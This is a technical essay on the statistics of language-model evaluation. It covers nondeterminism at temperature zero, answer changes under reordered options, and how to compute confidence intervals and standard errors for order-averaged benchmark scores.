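Even with greedy decoding, two runs of the same prompt can produce different replies because the computed probabilities differ slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit format that many models use. The next number above 1 in that format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.

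Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that repeated runs differ mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many there are. That number depends on traffic, which a user can neither see nor control. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics chip gives identical results every time, so the paper argues that the common explanation, that parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. *GYROval* (2026) attributes the variation to batching "rather than" rounding, but batching changes the results only because the sums are rounded.

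Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that added numbers in the same sequence regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. *GYROval* reports a smaller slowdown, with deterministic serving reducing a server's throughput by about a third.

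Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, using two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy was 9.2 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, but only 1.0 point on a 500-question mathematics test. On AIME'24, the two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. In a longer reply, a tiny numerical difference has more chances to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may then change. In one case, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%, while another put "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on both mathematics tests almost disappeared.

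Changing the chip, driver or software library can have the same effect, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which also cites experiments in which repeated temperature-zero runs differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated at temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs and 9% of Llama-3.1-8B's were distinct. Those figures count any change in wording, so the share of changed answers to multiple-choice questions would be lower.

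Correctness can also vary between repeat runs. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked ten models to count repeated letters in longer and longer sequences, and ran the test five times on each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one run at temperature zero, was consistently right or consistently wrong on 83% of the lengths that all five runs covered. Independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed on 87%. Temperature zero gave no visible gain in consistency, though this is only one model on one task.

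A same-order control therefore has to use the same settings as the reordered run. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested models' grammar judgements once at temperature zero and three times at each model's default temperature. These runs can be used to measure noise at the default temperature but not at zero, where there was no repeat run.

### Models with no temperature setting

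Of the 205 models in Dai and Fan's catalogue, 33 gave the user no control over temperature, including 27 from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Some of these services reject a request that sets a temperature. Others accept the request but ignore the temperature, which is worse for an evaluator because the log will show a temperature of zero that never took effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation of this behavior in its reasoning model. Two test calls at temperature zero produced the same final answer with different working.

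Google's policy on temperature has changed between Gemini releases. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation and the *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* both state that the service ignores custom values. Facet-Probe's control therefore ran at temperature zero against Google's advice for Gemini 3 models, and nobody could repeat it at that setting on the newer Flash models.

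The same problem affects Facet-Probe's ranking of models. Gemini ran at temperature zero, but the Anthropic and OpenAI services rejected that setting, so their models ran with the providers' own sampling. Some of Gemini-Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5 may come from that difference. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so Paruchuri and colleagues give the dates on which they ran the tests.

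### When a new order changes the question

Flip rates are only meaningful if the correct answer stays the same in every order. Suppose three photographs show a dog, a cat and a horse, and the question asks which animal is in the second one. If the evaluator swaps the last two photographs, the correct answer changes from cat to horse. A model that identifies every animal correctly will change its answer, and the evaluator will record a flip and a wrong answer, while a model that always replies "cat" will appear perfectly stable.

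Paruchuri and colleagues screened the items for such references, which left only 18 of the 70 from Mantis-Eval. That is too few to support a conclusion, so the findings about image order depend mainly on MedFrameQA. The team had asked other models to classify the causes of flips before it applied this screen, and it now treats the image results as exploratory.

Answer options that refer to one another need the same care. An evaluator can exclude such items, as Facet-Probe did with images. Another option is to keep "all of the above" last and shuffle the rest, though this leaves only 6 of the 24 possible orders for a four-option item. With images, the evaluator can give each one a name that stays with it when the order changes, provided that the question uses those names instead of "first" or "second". Each of these fixes changes the test slightly, so its results are no longer strictly comparable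 with those from the original version.

### Where order made no difference

Two experiments with the Gemini models found almost no flips. In one, the model chose a software tool from a list of descriptions. When the request clearly pointed to one tool, none of the 200 items flipped over six orders. The other experiment reordered the worked examples that came before grade-school mathematics problems, and at most 0.5% of 200 items flipped.

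Both results apply only to easy cases. The models chose the right tool 96% to 100% of the time, so few choices could flip. On harder requests, accuracy fell to about 77% and the flip rate rose to 52% for Gemini-Pro and 55% for Gemini-Flash. Reordering the worked examples that precede programming tasks produced flip rates of 32% to 54%, perhaps because a task often has several correct programs and the examples influence which one the model writes.

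### The value of two, three and six calls

Running a model on several orderings of the same input can also help improve or screen its answers. Paruchuri and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, averaging the results over 26 combinations of Gemini model, type of reordering and test.

| Method | Calls per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 62.9% |
| Answer only if two calls agree | 2 | 64.8% of the items answered |
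| Majority of three | 3 | 64.8% |
| Majority of six | 6 | 64.0% |
| Worst order, chosen with the answer key | 6 | 58.0% |
| Best order, chosen with the answer key | 6 | 67.4% |

Three calls gained 1.9 points of accuracy over one call, and six calls gained less than that. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these averages, so the drop from three calls to six may be due to chance. The results give no sign that calls four to six improved accuracy, and these calls are more useful for measuring instability.

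The two-call method costs the least to run, but it answers only 79.7% of items and passes the rest to a person or another system. On text tests, it caught between 47% and 80% of the items whose answers changed across six input orders. The paper estimates that accuracy would be about 59% if every unanswered item counted as wrong. Multiplying the average share of items answered by the average accuracy on those items gives only 52%, so 59% would require the two calls to agree far more often on the tests where the models were accurate.

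It is also unclear whether the extra calls should use new orders. In a direct comparison, voting over repeated samples in one order beat voting over different orders by 5 to 11 points for answer options, but voting over six different orders was up to 9 points better for evidence passages. Li and Li's results were similarly mixed.

Changing the prompt was no more reliable. Asking Gemini-Pro to restate the evidence in a standard form first cut its flip rate on MedXpertQA from 30% to 18%, but Gemini-Flash's rose from 26% to 30%, and neither model improved on mathematics problems with pictures. Raising the limit on Gemini-Pro's reasoning from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000 reduced flips on MedXpertQA from 41% to 28%. It made no difference on MMLU-Pro, where only about 11% of the model's answers flipped to begin with.

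## Anthropic's standard errors applied to repeated orderings

An order-averaged score needs a confidence interval to show how much it would change with other questions or orders. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, gives the standard formulas for benchmark scores. It covers models whose replies vary at random and does not discuss the order of answer options. The formulas still apply if a randomly drawn order replaces the randomly drawn reply.

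### Questions as a sample from a larger population

Miller treats the items in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The score on item $i$ has two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's average score on the item over endless repetitions, and $\epsilon_i$ is the random deviation in the reply that the evaluator happened to get. The target is the mean of $x$ over the whole population, which is generalized accuracy, not accuracy on the fixed set of items. With $n$ items and an average score of $\bar{s}$, the standard error is

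$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2},$$

and the 95% interval is $\bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to about $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. A score of 70% on 1,000 items then has an interval of 2.8 points either side.

The short version of the formula does not work for fractional scores. Order-averaged scores are fractional, because an item the model gets right in three of four orders scores 0.75. Miller points out that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models used the short version for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

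Both versions assume that the evaluator drew the items independently. Reading tests break this assumption when they ask several questions about one passage, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It is equivalent to adding up the deviations from the average within each group $g$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in } g}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

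If scores within a group tend to be high together or low together, their deviations pile up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the simple standard error. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | What forms a group | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
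| DROP | questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | one problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM is the closest match to repeated orderings. Its 2,500 rows are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Similarly, an item presented in four orders produces four rows but is still one item.

### Order as the within-item part

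Under strictly deterministic decoding, the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so $\epsilon_i$ is zero for a fixed order. If the evaluator draws the order at random, $\epsilon_i$ can vary again. As with the shuffled MMLU questions, let $p_i$ be the share of item $i$'s possible orders in which the model is right. The score from a single random order then has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$.

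The variance of the order-averaged accuracy follows in three steps:

1. For one item, the average over $K$ independently drawn orders has expected value $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$.
2. Across items, the law of total variance adds the variance of the expected values to the average of the variances. Write $\sigma_B^2$ for the variance of $p_i$ between items and $\sigma_W^2$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ within items. An item's average score then has variance $\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K$.
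3. The benchmark score is the mean of $n$ independent item averages, so its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}\right).$$

Adding orders reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both. Miller gives the same formula for repeated replies, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* uses the same law to express total noise as the sum of prediction noise and data noise.

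The 200-item example used earlier to compare scoring rules shows the calculation. The model was right in four, three, two, one and no orders on 120, 16, 14, 20 and 30 items, for an average of 72%. The variance of the 200 item averages is 0.151, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.151/200} = 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval is 72% ± 5.4 points, or 66.6% to 77.4%. The evaluator can compute it without knowing $\sigma_B^2$ or $\sigma_W^2$, because the spread of the item averages already reflects both. Miller's clustered formula, applied to the 800 separate answers with each item as a cluster, gives practically the same interval.

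Separating the two parts is useful for planning the next test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give estimators that need at least two answers per item:

$$\hat{\sigma}_W^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\bar{Y}_i(1-\bar{Y}_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_B^2 = s^2-\frac{\hat{\sigma}_W^2}{K},$$

where $\bar{Y}_i$ is an item's average and $s^2$ is the variance of those averages. The factor $K/(K-1)$ corrects for the fact that a few answers vary less around their own average than around the true one. In the example, $\hat{\sigma}_W^2$ is 0.068 and $\hat{\sigma}_B^2$ is 0.134. About two thirds of the variance of a single answer comes from differences between items.

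### Counting 800 answers as 800 questions

An evaluator who pools all 800 answers and applies the short formula gets

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{800}} = 3.1 \text{ points},$$

which is 42% narrower than the correct 5.4. The figure of 3.1 would be right for 800 different items with one order each. Survey statisticians measure the damage from pooling with the design effect, $1+(K-1)\rho$, where $\rho=\sigma_B^2/(\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2)$ is the correlation between two answers to the same item. Here $\rho$ is 0.66 and the design effect is 3.0, so the 800 answers carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

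Pooling also makes the interval too wide when the set of items is fixed. Only the within-item variance affects how far the 72% might move under other input orderings of the same 200 items, so the margin is $1.96\sqrt{\sigma_W^2/(nK)}$, or 1.8 points.

Zhou and colleagues found the same double error in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3 where the service allowed it. For the typical model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on those 99. With correctly computed intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

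Treating repeated runs as independent understates standard errors most when the runs barely differ. *GYROval*, a test of the values that models express, ran each of its 225 scenarios 30 times at temperature zero on most of its models. Counting each model's 6,750 replies as independent would have shrunk the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5, so the paper uses the scenario as its unit of analysis.

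### When all items share an arrangement

So far every item has had its own random orders. Many evaluators instead apply one arrangement to the whole test at a time: the original order in the first run, the reverse in the second, and so on. Some arrangements may then be easier for the model across the board, for example because most correct answers come first. A model of this adds a common effect $c_o$ for each arrangement:

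$$Y_{io} = \mu + a_i + c_o + e_{io},$$

where $a_i$ is the item's effect and $e_{io}$ is whatever is particular to that item in that order. If the arrangements are random draws and $\sigma_C^2$ is the variance of the common effect, the score's variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{K}+\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}\right).$$

The first term shrinks with more orders but not with more items. The item-level standard error does not include it, because a good order raises all item scores together and leaves their spread unchanged.

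Suppose the common effect has a standard deviation of 2 points. With four arrangements, it adds 1 point of standard error, and the example's margin rises only from 5.4 to 5.7. On a test of 20,000 similar items, the item-level formula would give a margin of 0.5 points when the true figure is 2.0. A large benchmark therefore needs either more arrangements or separately drawn arrangements for each item, which would remove the common term. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same kind of limit on precision for tests in which other language models mark the answers. Judges' disagreements about whole systems do not average out over items, so only adding judges reduces the resulting error.

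Comparing the scores of the separate runs can show whether arrangements have a common effect across questions. If the example's four columns are four shared arrangements, their scores are 71.0%, 73.5%, 70.5% and 73.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If flips favoured no arrangement, the expected standard deviation would be about 1.8 points ($\sqrt{0.068/200}$). There is therefore no sign of a common effect, but a small one could easily go undetected with only four scores.

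The same four scores give an interval for order alone. Their standard error is $1.47/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.74 points. Because four scores estimate the standard deviation poorly, the multiplier comes from Student's $t$ distribution and is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The resulting interval is 72 ± 2.3 points. It includes any common effect, which the 1.8-point margin does not. But if all four runs had scored exactly 72%, its width would have been zero, even though a different set of 200 items could still give a noticeably different score.

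A $t$-interval over runs makes little sense when each item has its own shuffles, because relabeling each item's shuffles would change the four run scores without changing any answers, whereas the 1.8-point margin does not depend on the labels.

### When the orders tried are most of the orders possible

The formulas above treat the supply of orders as unlimited, but a four-option item has only 24. If the $K$ orders are a random selection without repeats from $M$, a finite-population correction applies to the within-item part:

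$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2+\left(1-\frac{K}{M}\right)\frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}\right).$$

| Options | Possible orders ($M$) | Orders tried ($K$) | Share of the order term left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 83% |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0% |
| 5 | 120 | 4 | 97% |

In the 200-item example, the correction reduces the margin of error due to order, with the items held fixed, from 1.8 to 1.7 points. The same factor applies to a common effect drawn from the same limited set of orders. The 5.4-point interval needs no adjustment, because the observed spread of the item averages already reflects how the evaluator drew the orders.

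In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) predicted how much a score's standard deviation would grow when an evaluator took the same number of problems from fewer sources. Leaving out the finite-population correction made the predictions wrong by 13% to 35%, though this result is for groups of related problems, not orders. The correction also applies to items when an evaluator runs only part of a fixed benchmark to estimate the score on all of it. In that case, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-item variance by one minus the share of items sampled.

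The four cyclic rotations need separate treatment because they are not a random sample of orders. The order term is zero if the target is the average over those rotations, but the formula for random orders is only approximate if the target is the average over all 24 orders. Rotations put the correct answer in every position once, so their average should be closer to the full average than that of four random orders when position is the main influence.

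### More orders or more items

The estimated variances let an evaluator predict the interval for designs that nobody has run:

| Design | Calls to the model | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one order each | 200 | ± 6.2 points |
| 200 items, four orders each | 800 | ± 5.4 points |
| 200 items, unlimited orders | no limit | ± 5.1 points |
| 800 different items, one order each | 800 | ± 3.1 points |

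Running all 24 orders would also give about 5.1 points but would take 4,800 calls. With a fixed 800 calls, adding items narrows the interval far more than adding orders does. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves in general that, for a fixed number of answers, distinct items give the smallest variance.

Repetition can help more when the model gets more items right in some orders and wrong in others. In Miller's illustration, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Two replies per item then cut the variance by a third, four by a half and unlimited replies by two thirds, which would narrow the interval by 42%. Real tests tend to have fewer items with mixed results. In Zhou and colleagues' data, an average of 80% of problems passed on all five runs or failed on all five, so unlimited repetition could narrow the interval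 by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. The figure for the 200-item example is 19%.

New items cost money to write and check, and this can change the balance. If a new item costs $c_p$ and a call costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of repetitions is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

With the example's variances, four orders per item is best when a new item costs about 31 times as much as a call. Nearby numbers of orders work almost as well, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough.

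Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to estimate within-item variance, which takes two or three runs. This reason is even stronger for input orders, because a single random order per item gives a valid confidence interval for average accuracy but doesn't show how often answers change with the order.

With hosted models, the evaluator must also choose between sending new orders and repeating the same order. If the evaluator sends each of $K$ orders $R$ times, the order part of an item's variance shrinks as $K$ grows, and the repeat-run noise shrinks as $K \times R$ grows. For a fixed number of calls, this noise is therefore the same however the evaluator divides them, and the order part is smallest when every call uses a new order. Repeats are still necessary for a same-order control. *GYROval* cites a study with the same arithmetic in which going from 1 to 20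 repeats raised a reliability coefficient (on a 0 to 1 scale) only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Small tests

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well this approximation holds on small tests. They simulated models with known accuracies, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

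They recommend two alternatives for questions marked right or wrong. The Wilson interval asks which true accuracies $\theta$ would make the observed score unsurprising:

$$\left|\bar{s}-\theta\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

The standard error here uses the candidate accuracy $\theta$, not the observed score, so it does not vanish when the model gets everything right. The other alternative is Bayesian. It starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on $S$ correct answers out of $n$, which gives a $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+n-S)$ distribution whose middle 95% is the interval. Both take a line or two of code. For a 20-question test in one order, they compare as follows:

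| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 69.6% to 97.0% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The normal approximation includes impossible accuracies in the first row and claims certainty in the second.

Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the title of their paper suggests. Miller relies on the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. They call the 92.5% coverage at 100 questions "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong. That coverage corresponds to an interval about 9% too narrow, while pooling the answers in the 200-item example made the interval 42% too narrow. Their simulation also includes many accuracies close to 0 or 1, where the approximation is worst.

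Neither the Wilson formula nor the simple Bayesian one can be applied directly to order-averaged scores, because both require independent right-or-wrong answers. Applying them to all 800 answers would repeat the pooling error. For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the overall one. In their simulations, it was the only method with the right coverage at every test size. An evaluator could treat each item as a group and its $K$ orders as the members. However, the model can be hard to fit when most items are always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues report that a similar fit to their programming results was sensitive for this reason.

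Running more orders does not help here, because 20 items still form only 20 groups. In Qiu's experiments on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the target only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. When all the problems came from a single source, as in one of Qiu's programming tests, resampling sources failed every time because there was only one source to draw from.

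Qiu got better results by estimating $\rho$ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widening the interval by the square root of the design effect. For single-attempt scores, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. Qiu warns that $\rho$ is specific to a model and benchmark, so a value from one model may not suit another.

### Comparing two models

A difference between two models has its own standard error. If each has one of 2.7 points and the evaluator ignores that both answered the same items, the 95% margin on the difference is 7.6 points. Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item first and applying the usual formula to the differences, which is equivalent to

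$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' item scores. If $r$ is 0.5, the margin falls to 5.4 points. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, puts the correlation between leading models at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests. With repeated orderings, the natural score to subtract is each item's average over its orders.

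Using the same arrangements for both models also keeps effects they share out of the difference between their scores. Generalizability theory, the branch of measurement statistics behind several of these formulas, distinguishes absolute error from relative error. Absolute error includes effects that shift all scores up or down together, while relative error includes only effects that change their ranking (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). For example, an arrangement that raises both models' scores by two points makes each score less certain but leaves the difference between them unchanged. If it raises only one model's score, the effect remains in the difference.

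Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. Suppose both models have the variances from the 200-item example and their $p_i$ values have a correlation of 0.5. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10.3 points with one order per item, or 8.1 points with four. Detecting a 3-point difference with four orders would take about 1,470 items.

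### What stands after the plus-or-minus sign

An evaluator could report the 200-item result in five ways, all of them correct and all written as 72 plus or minus something:

| Quantity | Figure after ± | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the run scores | 1.5 | how far a single run strays from the average |
| Standard error of their mean | 0.7 | choice of orders |
| 95% $t$-interval over runs | 2.3 | choice of orders |
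| Standard error over items | 2.7 | choice of items and orders |
| 95% interval over items | 5.4 | choice of items and orders |

The largest figure is more than seven times the smallest. A range, here 70.5% to 73.5%, is easy to understand but tends to widen with every extra run. If the scores are normally distributed, it averages about twice the standard deviation for four runs and about three times for ten. With more runs, the standard deviation stabilizes and the standard error of the mean keeps shrinking. Only the figures in the last two rows apply to new questions.

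*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* reports both kinds of 95% interval for the same model and test. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 50.9 ± 2.8% on 1,221 commonsense questions under greedy decoding, with the interval computed by resampling the questions. At a temperature of 0.2, it scored 50.4 ± 0.5%, with the interval computed from five runs with different random seeds. The second interval is far narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

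This affects the paper's conclusions. The paper reports that its new method gives a statistically significant improvement under random sampling, where the intervals come from seeds. Under greedy decoding, it says the intervals are too wide to determine whether the method helps. On the two smallest tests, the margins of about 6 points exceed the method's gains of at most about 5 points. However, checking whether separate intervals overlap is a crude test, because every method answered the same questions. An interval for the item-by-item differences would show more clearly whether the method helped.

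Readers can misjudge even a correct error bar if it has no label. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) notes that most AI companies that draw error bars show one standard error on either side. Such a bar contains the true value in only about 68% of repetitions, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does. If two models' one-standard-error bars just touch and the errors are independent and equal, a difference that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for 95% intervals that just touch. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, ideally with shading that fades out beyond the ends so that readers do not treat them as a sharp cutoff.

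Miller prefers to print the standard error in brackets beneath the score, along with the number of questions and of groups. This suits tables because readers can combine standard errors when they compare models. For repeated orderings, the entry also needs to include the number of orders per item and whether all items used the same orders. Readers can reconstruct the 5.4-point interval from "72.0% (SE 2.7, 200 items, 4 random orders each)".

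### Lowering the temperature to reduce the variance

Deterministic decoding removes the random part of each reply, but it can also increase the variance between items, so it is not a reliable way to narrow an interval. Miller advises against it "unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature". The argument uses a true-or-false test in which a model's chance of answering correctly at $T=1$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so the variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets an item right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. Half the items then score 1 and half score 0, which triples the variance between items to 1/4.

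The comparison assumes that the evaluator would otherwise have averaged away the randomness. With one sampled reply per item at $T=1$, the total variance is 1/12 between items plus 1/6 within them, or 1/4, the same as at temperature zero. Using temperature zero does, however, give up the chance to remove the 1/6, either by sampling each item many times or by using the probability of the correct answer as the score.

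Evaluators can also average the probability of the correct answer across orders if the model answers without writing out its reasoning and the service reveals the probabilities. In the earlier example of the capital of France, the model gave Paris a probability of 45% in one order and 41% in another, so the item's average score is 43%. Greedy decoding picked Paris in the first order and Budapest in the second, which gave the item a score of 50%.

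Temperature can shift the average as well as the variance. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer run from 1/3 to 1. The average is 2/3 at $T=1$ but 3/4 at temperature zero, because three quarters of the items have a chance above one half. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports a real case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when an organisation was founded. It answered 1986 every time at temperature zero, while its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. The correct year was 1992, so the average at the default temperature was the better estimate. This is only one question, so we can't tell from it how common such shifts are.

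Running several orders at temperature zero restores some of the variation within items, but perhaps not much. Suppose the chance of a correct answer in Miller's first example shifts by up to 10 percentage points either way from one order to another, with all shifts equally likely. Only items with a chance between 40% and 60% can then flip between right and wrong. Averaging over unlimited orders would reduce the variance from 0.25 to about 0.22, while averaging over random replies could reduce it to 0.083.

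Miller's exception covers many of the evaluations that use repeated orderings. A team that will run a model at temperature zero wants to know how accurate that deterministic system is. The variance of 1/4 and the average of 3/4 both describe that system correctly, so the variance is not inflated and the average is not biased. Burkert and colleagues defend temperature zero for translation because users usually prefer faithful, repeatable output to variety.

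The defence fails when an evaluator tests a model at temperature zero and then describes how it behaves at its default setting. To address this, *GYROval* reran 11 of its 20 models at the temperature their developers recommend. The models ranked similarly at both settings, although the paper acknowledges that its main scores carry any bias that temperature zero introduces. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats temperature as a fixed choice whose effect does not shrink with more items, prompts or repeats. It recommends reporting the score along with how much it changes between settings.

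## NIST's two kinds of accuracy and the variation an interval leaves out

The 200-item example produced two correct 95% intervals from the same answers: ±1.8 points for the model's accuracy on those 200 items, and ±5.4 points for its accuracy on new questions of the same kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these two targets *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026). Neither interval includes the variation from a choice the evaluator makes once for the whole test, such as the wording of the prompt. On a large test, leaving out that variation can matter more than which target is chosen.

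### Two targets for one score

Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of getting item $i$ right over whatever varies between trials, such as the order of the options or the random sampling of tokens. Benchmark accuracy is the average of $p_i$ over the $n$ items in the test, and generalized accuracy is its average over the whole population of similar items:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[p_i].$$

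The observed score $\bar{Y}$ misses $G$ by the sum of two errors:

$$\bar{Y}-G = (\bar{Y}-A)+(A-G).$$

The first error comes from running a limited number of trials and the second from having a limited number of items. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the item scores by $\sqrt{n}$. That standard deviation includes both the variation between trials and the differences in difficulty between items, so the formula measures the two errors together. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because differences in difficulty cause no uncertainty when the items are fixed. In the 200-item example, the first error has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the second 2.6, and the two combined 2.7.

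The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy can determine whether an evaluator finds a difference between two models. Suppose both models have the variances of the 200-item example, and the evaluator draws four orders for each model separately. The 95% margin on the difference in benchmark accuracy is 2.6 points. For generalized accuracy, it is 5.4 points if the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5. A four-point gap is therefore clear evidence that one model is better on these 200 items, but weak evidence that it would be better on another 200. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, notes that some pairs of models may be in this position on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

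Benchmark accuracy suits a team that runs the same fixed test before every software release to check whether anything has changed. Most published scores are used to support broader claims, and NIST considers generalized accuracy a reasonable measure for those. However, generalized accuracy refers to a hypothetical population of questions. Benchmark writers rarely draw their questions at random from a larger set, so "similar questions" means those the writers would have produced if they had continued in the same way.

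### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other fields have long used and AI evaluators mostly have not. A simple version for model $m$ and item $i$ is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which is limited to values between 0 and 1. The term $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. "Mixed" means that the equation combines fixed quantities (the abilities of particular models) with random ones (item difficulties drawn from a bell curve whose width $\tau$ is estimated from the data). Facet-Probe uses the same kind of equation, with extra terms for order.

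Treating each item's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve keeps the estimates sensible when there are few trials. If every model failed an item, its estimated difficulty would otherwise be infinite, but the mixed model gives it a high value that is still plausible under the bell curve.

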